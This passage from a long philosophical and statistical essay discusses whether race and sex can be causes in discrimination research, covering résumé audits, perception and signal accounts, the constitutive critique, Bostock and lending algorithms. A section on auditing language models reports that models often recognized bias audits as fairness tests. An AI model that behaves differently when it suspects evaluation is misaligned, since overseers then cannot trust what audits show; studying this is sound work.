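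One obstacle is a lack of overlap between groups. To compare people who are alike in other respects X, a study needs members of each group at every value of X that occurs in the population. Statisticians call this condition positivity and write it as Pr(A = a | X = x) > 0. The lender from earlier meets it. Of the 1,200 applicants with long credit records, 400 belong to group B, so the probability of belonging to B given a long record is one third. If banks had shut out B completely, that probability would be zero, and no amount of data on the lender's decisions would show how it treats B applicants with long records.

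Tolbert's historical examples include slavery in the American South and the caste system in India, which kept whole groups out of privileged positions. The present-day United States has rich Black neighbourhoods and poor white ones, but some places have too few for a good comparison. The more thorough the discrimination, therefore, the harder its effects are to estimate. Tolbert suggests that this is a reason to support reparations, since a more equal society would be easier to study.

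The second obstacle is that "race" may lump together things with different effects. Tolbert compares it with total cholesterol, which combines one type that raises the risk of heart disease with another that lowers it. Setting someone's total to a given number doesn't determine their risk, because that depends on the mix. Similarly, a study of income that uses the category "Black" groups recent Nigerian immigrants, who may have benefited from selective immigration policies, with the descendants of people enslaved in America. Tolbert thinks we might learn the effects of ancestry, immigration history or wealth and still have to suspend judgment about race.

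Tolbert credits the statistician Daniel Malinsky with an objection to the point about overlap. Income and neighbourhood come after race in the causal order, so a study of race's total effect shouldn't hold them fixed. It might adjust for age and gender, where overlap is no problem. Tolbert replies that the causal order is circular. On the philosopher Sally Haslanger's account, groups become races by being placed in a social hierarchy, so wealth and neighbourhood also help to form race.

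This reply is less convincing than the original point. A group's poverty may well have helped to make it a race over several generations, but that isn't a causal loop within one person's life. Other people usually classify a child by race long before she has an income of her own, so her income can't have caused the classification. If her position in the hierarchy is part of what her race is, that is a different and deeper problem than confounding.

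Tolbert's evidence also supports a narrower claim than his premise. He shows that the conditions for inferring an effect of race often fail, but his premise covers every outcome in every population. It would be more reasonable to check overlap and ambiguity in each study. Agnosticism based on those checks can end when the data improve, unlike Holland's position.

### What the principle rules out

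"No causation without manipulation" is false if it means that something can be a cause only if someone can manipulate it. But a causal claim still needs to specify the change it is about, and describing a manipulation is useful because it usually does this. This requirement rules out any estimate of "the effect of being a woman" that doesn't specify when the change happens and what else changes with it. It also counts against definitions of harm that compare a person's life with her life "in another group" without giving those details.

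The principle "no causation without manipulation" doesn't affect the many questions in which group membership only determines whom to study. Holland himself thought that race matters in causal research because interventions can have different effects on people of different races. Daniel and colleagues give the example of the British guidelines on alcohol. A committee reviewed the effects of drinking on men and women separately, which didn't require imagining a man as a woman, and then recommended the same limits for both. *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions* (VanderWeele and Robinson, 2014) shows that some estimates of a "race effect" can be interpreted as the inequality that would remain if racial groups had the same distribution of socioeconomic status early in life.

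The principle also doesn't rule out acts and policies as causes, as in the bus case. Holland could deny that belonging to group B caused anyone to be refused a loan, and still agree that the new model caused group B to receive 40 fewer loans.

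## Can a study vary something that stands in for the group?

Donald Rubin, who helped coin the motto that seemed to rule out race as a cause, later helped work out a way around it. Although researchers cannot change a job applicant's race, they can change what an employer believes it to be. Social scientists have done this since at least 1970 by sending employers fictitious applications under different names.

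The best-known example is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004), an experiment in Boston and Chicago. Between July 2001 and May 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job ads with 4,870 made-up résumés. Most employers got four, two stronger and two weaker. They randomly gave one résumé in each pair a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh, and the other a distinctively Black one, such as Lakisha Washington. They found possible first names in Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in Chicago which race they associated with each. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which are distinctively Black in the records, because many people didn't recognise them as such.

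Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names. The gap of 3.2 percentage points was about as large as the gain from eight extra years of work experience. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names. Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned the names to résumés at random, so the names must have caused the overall gap. They acknowledged that they had measured invitations to interview, not job offers, and that some employers may not have noticed the names.

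The experiment had no applicants, so it didn't change anyone's race. It therefore isn't obvious that the result is about race, and there are three main accounts of what it is about.

### What did the name change?

On the first account, the study changed a perception. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, replace a person's actual race with a decision-maker's perception of it. The employer receives the treatment, which takes effect when she first perceives the applicant's race. This timing addresses Malinsky's point that a study of race's total effect shouldn't hold fixed what comes later, such as income. An employer's perception comes after the applicant's schooling and can't have affected it, so a study of that perception can hold schooling fixed. The timing also determines which figure applies to Maria, the nurse from the mining town. The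 hospital learned her sex after she had trained, so the loss due to its perception is $2,000 a year, regardless of the mine.

Greiner and Rubin apply the idea to death penalty cases, where several officials may each form their own perception at a different time, so researchers have to specify whose perception they mean. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, thinks this requires too much detail, since we can see discrimination in callback rates without knowing how many people read a résumé or when one of them noticed the name. He also points out that perception can't replace race everywhere in a causal model. If an applicant lacks a qualification because of earlier discrimination, the perception of the person hiring her today can't explain why she lacks it.

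Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, break race into elements and study them one at a time. A researcher can expose decision-makers to a single racial cue, or compare members of the same group who differ in one element, such as skin tone. In a 2025 lecture, *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, Wasow and Sen cite research on Haiti, where most people identify as Black and skin tone explains more economic variation than racial category does. In Guatemala, the categories matter more. People acquire the elements at different ages, since they have a skin tone from birth but may move to a new neighbourhood at 30.

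The same approach works for tests. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* discusses a basketball question from the SAT, the American college admissions exam, on which boys did much better than girls in the 1980s. It proposes asking how a girl would have done with a typical boy's exposure to sports, instead of how she would have done as a boy. A school could give her that exposure, and an examiner could rewrite the question. But this comparison measures the effect of exposure to sports. To call it an effect of gender, we need a rule for which elements belong in the bundle, and Weinberger complains that Sen and Wasow don't supply one. He also doubts that a name is part of race. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names for the information they would give employers, which makes a name more like a sign of race than a part of it.

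Weinberger's own account builds on this, using three variables: a category C, such as race; a signal S, such as a name; and an outcome Y, such as a callback. The signal tracks the category, meaning we can say what S would normally have been if C had been different. A researcher sets S to that value and leaves C unchanged. If Y changes, he takes this as evidence that C affects Y through signals of that kind. Weinberger compares race to the authenticity of a painting. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original to find out how much authenticity adds to the price, but someone could find out by varying a sign of authenticity, for example by labeling an original as a forgery and seeing what buyers offer.

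His account also covers studies in which nobody fakes anything. Grogger and Ridgeway (2006) compared the racial make-up of police traffic stops by day and by night, assuming that officers can't see a driver's race in the dark. Darkness blocks the signal of race without making any driver look like a member of another race.

Weinberger's view requires signals to track the category, so it implies that a white man rejected by an employer who mistakenly believes he is Black has not suffered racial discrimination. Weinberger accepts that this may be controversial. Under Lippert-Rasmussen's definition, which counts mistaken beliefs, the man has suffered racial discrimination. Weinberger considers such cases too unusual to build a theory on. Setting them aside is reasonable in a study of how discrimination usually works, but a definition of harm that excluded them would have a strange gap, since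 the man is rejected for the same reason a Black applicant would be.

| | What does the study vary? | For whom? | When? | What is the result about? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | The race a decision-maker believes someone to be | The decision-maker | When she first perceives race | Her response to that belief |
| Component | One trait, such as exposure to sports | Usually the group member | Whenever the trait can change | That trait |
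| Signal | A sign that normally tracks race | The decision-maker | When the sign reaches her | The effect of race through such signs, in that setting |

### What else does a name tell an employer?

An employer who reads "Lakisha" may infer not only that she is Black but also that she grew up poorer than most Black women did. Bertrand and Mullainathan's names exaggerated class differences between Black and white people. Among Black girls with the names they used, 61% had mothers who had finished high school, compared with 70% of all Black girls born in Massachusetts in those years. For white girls, the figures were 92% and 84%.

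Within each race, names associated with better-educated mothers did not get more callbacks, which is some evidence that employers were not responding to class. The correlation between mothers' education and callbacks was negative in all four combinations of race and sex, though never statistically significant. Aisha, for example, had the best-educated mothers of the nine Black female names and got the fewest callbacks. But with at most nine names in each group, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect of class.

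A researcher can reduce this problem by choosing better names. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) raises another problem that no choice of name would fix. Someone who believes that an applicant is Black may therefore form beliefs about her income, her neighbourhood and whether she has a criminal record. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that these beliefs are often part of what it is to perceive race in a society like the United States. If so, a study can't remove them and measure the effect of perceived race alone.

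They apply the argument to prosecutors who decide whether to charge people the police have arrested. The quantity that researchers usually want to estimate is

E[Y(D = b, X = x) − Y(D = w, X = x)],

where Y is the charging decision, D is whether the prosecutor perceives the person as Black (b) or white (w), X is everything else in the file, and E means an average over cases. The formula suggests that D can change while X stays the same.

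Suppose, though, that the police arrested both men in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. A prosecutor may not be surprised that the Black man was there, but may wonder what the white man was doing there. If the prosecutor thinks that Black men are more likely to get arrested, a clean record is also more surprising in a Black man's file than in a white man's. Two men with identical files can therefore still differ in how surprising those files are given their race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann rewrite the formula so that X always appears together with the race of the person it describes.

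Suppose a hiring manager has nothing else against Black applicants but tends to assume that they have criminal records. If the applications don't mention records, she calls back fewer Black applicants. If every application says "no criminal record" and she believes it, the gap disappears. A researcher could present either version as measuring the effect of perceived race. One who adds the line to remove a "confounder" has in effect decided that acting on the manager's assumption isn't the kind of discrimination the study is about. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this is a moral judgment about what employers may act on, and that researchers should defend it as one.

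Rose (2022), in *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research*, also treats race as a social category, but draws a more practical lesson. He wants researchers to measure the "first stage", which is how much a cue changes the social identity people perceive. Suppose that changing the name on an application lowers the callback rate by 3 percentage points, but 60% of employers notice that the name suggests a different race. The gap among those who notice would be 3 ÷ 0.6 = 5 percentage points. This calculation assumes that the name affects callbacks only through perceived race, so it fails if the name also suggests a poorer childhood than most members of that race had.

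Weinberger had already answered a related objection that Kohler-Hausmann made in 2018. She imagined a society in which Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass. An anthropologist who studied only the effects of capes would miss that people are giving way to rank. Weinberger agrees, but thinks that putting a cape on a Non-Royal is still a good way to find out whether people on this pavement treat the ranks differently, and that the test doesn't have to explain what rank is. Similarly, employers who received equivalent résumés called Lakisha back less often than Emily, whatever they inferred from her name.

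The reply works less well when there are too many signals to list. After a 2016 presidential debate, academics staged a play in which a man repeated Hillary Clinton's words and gestures and a woman repeated Donald Trump's. Many people in the audience disliked the male Clinton more than they had disliked the real one. This doesn't rule out that viewers had held Clinton's gender against her, because people react differently to a smiling man than to a smiling woman. Perhaps the actor should have smiled less, but once we start adjusting his behaviour, it is hard to know where to stop. Weinberger concludes that in cases like this, the claim that gender affected how viewers treated Clinton has no clear causal meaning.

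He also concedes that his method can't separate race from class, because choosing which signals to vary already assumes a boundary between them. This grants much of Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument. The résumé study still seems to be a causal test, since how callbacks respond to names is a fact about employers. We make the moral judgment when we decide which responses count as harm because of membership, and a definition that relied on such tests would have to state that judgment openly.

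### Swapping names for a language model

Some employers now use language models to screen applications, and auditors test these models by changing a name in the prompt. Bertrand and Mullainathan could hardly send one employer the same résumé under two names, so they had to compare averages. But an auditor can run the same application through a model under both names and observe both potential outcomes, which nobody can do for a patient and a drug. The auditor also controls everything the model receives, so an applicant's accent or smile can't affect the result.

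Early tests often found bias against minorities. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites one that used 42 prompt templates, in which models gave worse advice for names associated with racial minorities and women, and the worst for names associated with Black women.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles matched to real American job postings. The two profiles in a pair differed only in name, and the model had to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. GPT-3.5, from 2023, answered "yes" for white names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black names. None of the 13 models released since then significantly favoured white names. Four showed no clear gap and nine favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, although two of those nine results are not statistically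 significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Gao and colleagues think the reversal could be explained by changes in how developers train models after their initial training on text.

An average gap can hide many individual losses. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the largest gap in favour of Black names, at 3.01 points. It gave different answers to the two profiles in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total. These figures imply that only the Black-named candidate got a yes in about 2,180 pairs, and only the white-named candidate in about 1,460. If race made the difference each time, the model rejected people of both races because of their race, like the employer in *Bostock* who fires both Hannah and Bob. But some of these reversals may have had nothing to do with race, because replacing one white name with another could presumably also change a borderline decision.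 An auditor would need to swap names within each race to find out.

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, found a similar pattern one step earlier in the process. They had four models write nearly a million résumé summaries, varying the names. The facts stayed largely the same, but the evaluative language shifted slightly with the name, mostly in the most extreme summaries. When they simulated hiring with a language model as the judge, the summaries made decisions unstable in both directions rather than consistently worse for one group. An audit of average gaps alone might miss this instability.

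For more recent models, the evidence of a consistent racial preference is weaker still. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, about hiring, lending and medical triage. They put 40 pairs of first and last names on 12 basic applications in each field, and asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction. To test their method, they also planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings, and it reliably detected the larger ones but not the smallest, so the models could still have small biases. A candidate's place on the list mattered about as much as any demographic effect they measured.

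When Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models identical applications side by side under different names, the models ranked them equally every time. These ties are limited evidence of equal treatment, because the models often identified such requests as tests. Asked in an open-ended question what such a request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also ranked candidates equally when only a hobby differed, so the ties may just reflect identical content. To disguise the test, Vohra and Ravikiran mixed applications of different quality. The models then mentioned fairness testing only 2% of the time, and there was still no detectable racial gap in the rankings.

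### Controlling the input but not the inference

An auditor who controls every word of a prompt doesn't control what the model infers from it. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that the names they used suggest class as well as race. They also acknowledge that they did not measure how strongly the models picked up either, so their study lacks Rose's first stage. A null result could therefore mean that race made no difference to a model's decisions, or that the names barely conveyed race to it.

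If an auditor fills the gap by asking the model what race it takes the applicant to be, the answer may depend on how the auditor asks. When Vohra and Ravikiran used a multiple-choice question to ask what the disguised requests were for, the models picked fairness testing 70% of the time instead of 2%. They picked it 74% of the time for control requests that contained no racial contrast. Greiner and Rubin's account is also hard to apply because it is unclear what would count as the moment when a model first perceives race.

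An auditor could instead state the applicant's race in the prompt. This ensures that the model has the information, but Vohra and Ravikiran cite a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues in which models responded more favorably to an explicit label than to the same information conveyed indirectly. The study also found that models made racist decisions in response to dialect alone. A model that passes an audit using names may therefore fail one using another cue, and it isn't obvious which cue represents the group.

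Removing the cue is no easier. *Beyond the Name* (2026) tests constructed résumés for five ethnocultural groups in Australia and finds that group identity can still be recovered after de-identification. This doesn't show that it affects hiring decisions, but it does mean that an auditor who changes only the name may produce a résumé whose name points to one group and whose other details point to another. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's example of a white arrestee in Brownsville has the same problem, and a model might likewise respond to the mismatch.

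### No effect at the lender

Even a perfect swap test would find no effect in the lending example. The AI model doesn't use group membership, so changing only an applicant's group on paper would leave all 2,000 decisions the same. This result correctly rules out harm because of membership at the moment of decision.

But the old rule passes the same test, so the test can't detect that the switch reduced the number of loans to group B by 40. Detecting that loss requires comparing the group's loans under the old and new rules, but the test only compares two versions of an applicant under the same rule. The test also starts after the applicants have acquired their credit records, so it can't show whether banks refused to lend to B's members for generations.

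Sen and Wasow's approach does give a result here if we treat the credit record as one of the sticks. Under the old rule, a long record raised an applicant's chance of approval by 20 percentage points, from 50% to 70%. Under the new model, a long record raises that chance by 60 points, from 30% to 90%. Long records are 40 percentage points more common in group A than in group B, so the gap in approval rates between the groups grows from 0.4 × 20 = 8 points to 0.4 × 60 = 24. Record length accounts for the whole gap under both policies. Strictly speaking, though, this result is about credit records, and it would be about group B only if having a short record were part of what it is to belong to B.

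## Are race and sex partly made of the traits they are said to cause?

If a short credit record is part of belonging to group B, membership in B doesn't cause short records. Some philosophers and legal scholars similarly argue that many of the traits researchers list as effects of race or sex, such as where people live or what they study, are part of what race or sex is. This argument is called the constitutive critique.

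In *Racial difference and difference-making*, the philosopher Lily Hu (2026) describes a tension between two common ideas. Most scholars now define race by the many social differences between racial groups. They also think of a cause as something that makes a difference when everything else is equal. But if race consists of those differences, a comparison that makes everything else equal seems to remove race as well.

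### What make-up can change

In "White Like Me", a 1984 *Saturday Night Live* sketch, the Black comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up to find out how New Yorkers treat a white man. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, takes the sketch as a sign that manipulability is not the real problem. If the only obstacle were that nobody can change a man's race just before a police officer stops him, a disguise would get around it. Her objection is that even a perfect disguise changes only the signs of race. The argument runs roughly as follows:

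1. Race has an effect of its own only if someone could change a person's race and leave the person otherwise the same.
2. New make-up or a new name leaves the rest of the person alone, but it amounts to a change of race only if race consists of such signs.
3. Race does not consist of such signs. It is a social position that slavery, segregation, immigration law and other practices created, and the signs matter because of that position.
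4. So there is no effect of race alone for a study to find.

The third premise is social constructivism about race, which Kohler-Hausmann notes that most academics and judges say they accept.

Pearl could answer Holland by having Lady Nature assign race, but that answer does not work against Kohler-Hausmann's objection, because there is no "race on its own" for Lady Nature to assign. She could lighten a man's skin or give him different grandparents, but the effect of either change on his position depends on how millions of other people behave. Specifying the change more fully, as Rubin asked, would still not make it a change of race alone.

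However, race could be a social position and still be a cause. A £20 note is money only because of how people treat such notes, yet finding one can cause someone to buy a better lunch. The argument is a problem for causal claims about race only if the outcome, or a trait that the comparison holds fixed, is part of that social position.

### Women who apply to study maths

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, make this more specific claim about sex. They first distinguish two meanings of "because". A window breaks because someone threw a rock, and the throw comes first. It is summer in London because it is August, but August does not come before summer and bring it about. Similarly, two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom make up a water molecule rather than cause it. Removing one of the hydrogen atoms leaves a hydroxide ion, which behaves differently.

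Their target is modularity, and their main case is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Within departments the gap disappeared, and some departments favoured women slightly, because women more often applied to departments with many applicants for each place. Pearl's model of the case has two equations:

- department = f(sex)
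- admission = g(sex, department)

Pearl treats the direct effect of sex in the second equation as intentional discrimination. To isolate it, he can imagine that everyone applies to the maths department and then vary only the sex on the form. This assumes that breaking the link between sex and department leaves the second equation unchanged. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that maths is a "male-y thing". In such a society, being a man or a woman partly consists in being expected to like maths if you are a man and literature if you are a woman. If those expectations went away, "sex" would mean something else, and we would have no reason to think that admissions committees would respond to it in the same way.

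Suppose 90 men and 10 women apply to a maths department. The committee admits 40% of the men but only 30% of equally good women, partly because its members think of maths as a subject for men. The direct effect of sex is 10 percentage points. Now suppose women start to apply in the same numbers as men and keep doing so for 20 years. If the model is modular, the gap should still be 10 points, since only the first equation has changed, but that seems unlikely. If the gap falls to 2 points, most of the original gap depended on how few women applied, which the model treated as separate.

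A defender of causal models has a good answer to this example. The share of women among the applicants is a fact about the department, so the model can include it as another cause of the committee's attitudes. The example doesn't require that share to be part of sex. If one more woman applies this year, the share hardly changes and she still faces the 10-point penalty, which she would probably want a court to know about.

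Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that changes to a single person are easy to imagine. In their analogy with religion, Clara rejects Pope Francis and hasn't been to Mass since she was six, but she is still a Catholic. They deny that comparing many Claras with many observant Catholics would show what Catholicism would do without Mass, because Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is. In a modular model, Catholicism would be otherwise unchanged even if every Catholic began attending Saturday services at a synagogue. This is a good reason not to use the 10 points to predict what would happen after a large social change, but it doesn't show that 10 points is the wrong answer to how this committee treats women now.

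Hu and Kohler-Hausmann rely on a comparison with earlobes to argue that the pattern is part of sex, and not merely connected with it. In the example, an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a bully with attached earlobes used to hold her in a headlock. She is irrational and unfair, but few people would want a law against earlobe discrimination. More people would want one if schools steered children with attached earlobes away from maths and employers expected less of them. They conclude that the groups anti-discrimination law protects must consist in more than a shared physical trait.

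But Lippert-Rasmussen's definition of discrimination can also explain the earlobe case, because it covers only socially salient groups. On that definition, sex can be distinct from its importance in society. The example shows that discrimination needs a certain social background, but not that the background is part of the trait.

Some of this disagreement is about words. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use "sex" to mean a social status, and their argument doesn't challenge Pearl's claim that physical sex affects height. But it does matter for anyone who wants to divide the effects of a social status into direct and indirect ones. An essay in the online magazine Phenomenal World (2020) makes the same point about race, arguing that this division is ambiguous until someone says what race is and what counts as discriminating by race.

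### Two employees marry Bill

At the Supreme Court hearing for *Bostock* in October 2019, the employees' lawyer, Pamela Karlan, described two employees, a man and a woman, who have each just married a man named Bill. Their boss fires the man and gives the woman a few days off to celebrate. Karlan said this was discrimination because of sex. The other side replied that the right comparison was with a woman who had married a woman, since the boss would have fired her too.

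Dembroff, Kohler-Hausmann and Sugarman (2020), in *What Taylor Swift and Beyoncé Teach Us About Sex and Causes*, argue that causal reasoning can't decide between these comparisons. If we imagine the employee as a woman still married to Bill, the marriage becomes conventional. To keep it unconventional, we have to replace Bill with a wife. Neither comparison changes only the employee's sex, because the employee's sex helps determine what marrying Bill means to other people. Using the but-for test therefore means taking a view about what employers may do, although the test looks neutral.

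Dembroff and colleagues also accuse American conservatives of choosing whichever version suits them. In sex cases, conservatives change the person's sex along with conduct society associates with it, but in affirmative action cases they change only a marker of race. Liberals who do the reverse seem open to the same charge. The Court later ruled for the employees, using a comparison much like Karlan's.

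Dembroff and colleagues would replace the test with what they call social explanation. A court would find out what people expect of men and women, and then whether those expectations explain what the employer did. If they do, it would have to decide whether acting on them was wrong. This approach handles a case that the but-for test misses. Suppose a boss despises gentleness because he considers it effeminate, and he fires every gentle employee of either sex. A gentle man would have lost his job as a woman too, so his sex was not a but-for cause. But it would be hard to explain the firings without mentioning what the boss thinks of women. (The Court's example of Hannah and Bob is easier, because each of them would have kept the job if their sex had been different.)

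The last step is the difficult one, and Dembroff and colleagues only sketch it. Two judges could agree that an employer fired a woman for dressing like a man, but one might think that separate dress codes for men and women are harmless while the other thinks they keep women subordinate. Dembroff and colleagues would say that judges already make such choices under the but-for test but hide them.

Hu has since taken this argument further in two papers whose abstracts appear on PhilPeople, an online index of philosophers' work. *Sex Discrimination, Normativity, and Begging the Causal Question* (2025) argues that attempts to settle whether sex caused an outcome end up assuming an answer. *Normative Facts and Causal Structure* argues that in matters of race and sex, what causes what depends partly on moral and political facts. The two marriages to Bill support only the weaker conclusion that choosing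 between the comparisons is a moral matter. Once someone has chosen Karlan's, whether the boss would have fired a woman married to Bill is an ordinary fact about the boss.

### Discrimination and brutality

Kohler-Hausmann has a more general reason for thinking that no neutral test could work. The philosopher Bernard Williams used the term "thick ethical concept" for a concept that both describes and evaluates. Calling someone a coward, for example, describes how he behaves in danger and criticizes him for it. "Bad" is a thin concept because it evaluates an act without describing it. Kohler-Hausmann argues that discrimination is a thick concept, and that an act is discriminatory if it acts on or reproduces some aspect of a category such as race in a morally objectionable way.

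To apply this definition, we need an account of what makes up the category and a moral theory of how people may act on it. Kohler-Hausmann deliberately supplies neither, and calls them black boxes. Lawyers often distinguish acting on race from acting on something correlated with race, but she thinks this distinction fails if the correlated thing is part of what race is. Dembroff and colleagues give the example of an employer who promotes only people who have never been late or missed a day. This disadvantages women because they do more of the caring for others. If that arrangement is part of women's social position, an employer who acts on it is acting on sex. Lawyers could still separate the two kinds of discrimination in another way, such as by what the employer intended.

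However, thick concepts can have parts that anyone can check. We can count the bones an attack broke without settling the partly moral question of whether it was brutal. Similarly, we can count how many women the attendance rule keeps from promotion without the moral theory we may need to decide whether the rule is discriminatory.

### Is subordination part of being a woman?

Haslanger, whose book *Resisting Reality* (2012) Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite, builds harm into the definition of a group. Roughly, she holds that someone is a woman if and only if society systematically subordinates her in some respect, such as economically or legally, and marks her out for this by bodily features that people take as evidence of a female's role in reproduction. She defines races similarly, except that the features are ones people associate with ancestry from some region, and a race may be privileged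 instead of subordinated.

If Haslanger is right, some harm is part of a woman's social position rather than an effect of her being a woman. "She is subordinate because she is a woman" would be true by definition, like "it is summer because it is August". A study could still measure how much a particular law or employer lowers a woman's standing.

Haslanger's definition guarantees that every woman is subordinate, but it leaves open whether there are any women. Researchers still have to find out whether people in a given country subordinate others for having female bodies, so the definition alone does not win the argument. It does have the strange result that a queen whom nobody had ever subordinated in any respect would not be a woman. Haslanger can accept this because she is not trying to describe how people ordinarily use the word. She wants a concept that helps fight injustice, and she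 hopes for a time when there are females but no women in her sense.

Haslanger's definition also creates a more practical problem for measuring harm. Suppose a town has 1,000 female residents, 400 of them are subordinate in Haslanger's sense, and a new law frees 300 of the 400. Because only the subordinate residents count as women under her definition, the town has 400 women before the law and 100 afterwards. The share of women who are subordinate is 100% both times, so the law seems to have done nothing, although it has helped 300 people.

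The solution is to follow everyone with the bodily features that Haslanger's definition mentions, whether or not they are subordinate. The share who are subordinate then falls from 40% to 10%. Haslanger may be right about what a woman is, but to measure harm to women, we have to choose whom to follow without using the harm as a criterion.

### A town where boys become nurses

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would keep drawing diagrams but change what the lines mean. In a causal diagram of the Berkeley case, an arrow runs from sex to choice of department. In a constitutive diagram, men's and women's different choices would help make up the category of sex, along with career expectations and other practices. The lines would show what the category consists of, so no element would have to come before another in time.

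We can use such a diagram to ask a different counterfactual question, which is how the meaning of a group would change if its elements changed. For Maria, this means imagining the same woman in a town where boys train as nurses as often as girls do, or where the mine hires girls too. She doesn't have to become a man, and somebody might want to bring about the change. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann point out that anti-discrimination law is supposed to change what it means to be a woman, so it is odd to detect discrimination with a model in which that meaning never changes.

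The new question is hard to answer because the answer depends on which practice changes. If the mine had hired girls, Maria might have gone to work there and lost her job when it closed. If boys had trained as nurses, her hospital might pay men and women equally, or might pay all nurses more, or she might have faced more competition for the job. Changing several practices at once soon produces a town about which nobody has any data. A change in meaning also may not benefit anyone. "Woman" might come to mean something less restrictive in Maria's town while her pay stayed the same, so the diagram would need a separate measure of well-being before it could be used to identify harm.

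Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also leave open how to decide which traits belong in the diagram. They use the Pope's infallibility as an example of something that partly makes up Catholicism, but they add that it may not be one. They claim only that if it is, a model can't treat it as a separate cause or effect. That is fair as criticism of other people's models, but the lack of a way to choose the traits is a serious gap in an alternative to them.

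### Is a short credit record part of the group?

Hu (2024), in *What is "Race" in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?*, applies the constitutive view to algorithms that never receive race as an input. She defends "thick constructivism", the view that having a race means occupying a social position because of certain physical traits. Statistical regularities indicate what that position is. On this view, an algorithm that acts on the correlations that make up the position is acting on race. A thinner constructivism could accept that society invented racial categories but still treat race as a label, separate from facts such as a person's income and neighbourhood.

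In the lending example, 600 of the 800 applicants with short records belong to group B. On a thin view, the lender responds to credit records and not to B, but on a thick view, if short records are part of B's position, the lender acts on membership in B whenever it marks down a short record. The thick view seems closer to the truth than the swap test, which found no effect of any kind, at least if banks refused to lend to B's members for generations.

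But the thick view gives the same verdict on the old rule and the new AI model, because both mark down short records. We can't use it to show that the switch left B with 40 fewer loans, or that either policy is worse. *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination* proposes judging an algorithm by whether its use perpetuates or mitigates social stratification. By that standard the new model does badly, since it widens the gap in approval rates from 8 points to 24. But this is a causal claim about two policies, and we can check it without changing anyone's group.

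The constitutive critique is compatible with claims of this sort. Dembroff and colleagues themselves write of social arrangements causing a policy to disadvantage women. *On Interpreting Causal Effects of Race* (2022) goes further and defends estimates of the effects of race itself as a starting point for finding the mechanisms of racism that policies could change.

Thick constructivism could also count too many traits as part of race. White people presumably buy more sunscreen than Black people do, but a lender that rewarded customers for buying sunscreen would not obviously be acting on anyone's social position. Hu's definition can exclude sunscreen, because it covers only the correlations that make up the position, but we then need a way to tell which ones those are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes several rules for deciding when one trait is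 a proxy, or substitute, for another, and they disagree about short credit records:

- If a strong correlation is enough, the answer depends on where we set the threshold, since a quarter of the applicants with short records belong to group A.
- If a proxy must be useful for prediction only because it correlates with the group, a short record is probably not one, because it also tells a lender how little evidence there is that someone repays debts.
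- If a trait is a proxy when past injustice explains why it picks out the people it does, a short record is one, provided that banks did shut out B's members.
- If the lender's intentions decide the matter, a short record is a proxy only if the lender uses it in order to select by group.

The rule about past injustice fits the constitutive view best, because it treats short records differently from sunscreen and explains why the banks' history matters. Applying the rule still requires showing that the banks' refusals caused the short records.

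Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also respond to the worry about too many traits by saying that acting on sex or race isn't always wrong. A lender may have good reason to mark down short records even if having one is part of belonging to B. This reply avoids the conclusion that nearly every decision a bank makes is wrong, but it requires a moral theory to determine which ones are, and Kohler-Hausmann leaves that theory for another paper or book. Without it, a lender that accepted thick constructivism would know that using its model means acting on membership in B, but not whether doing so wrongs anyone.

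## Can causal models handle groups that are made up of other traits?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to models that contain both a group and the traits that make it up. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, by Milan Mossé, Kara Schechtman, Frederick Eberhardt and Thomas Icard, responds by putting the group and its traits into separate models. Leavitt instead lets the traits change along with the group and counts the result as an effect of the group. Both replies answer the charge that such effects are meaningless, but in hard cases someone must make a moral choice before either approach can be used to calculate the size of an effect.

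### Crimson, scarlet and red

Suppose a bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson ball. It seems true both that the bird pecked because the ball was crimson and that it pecked because the ball was red. Mossé and colleagues give each statement its own causal model. In the detailed model, the cause is a shade, such as crimson, scarlet, cyan or turquoise. In the simpler one, the cause is just red or blue. A single model with both variables would violate modularity, because nobody can turn a red ball blue without also changing its shade, but separate models avoid this problem.

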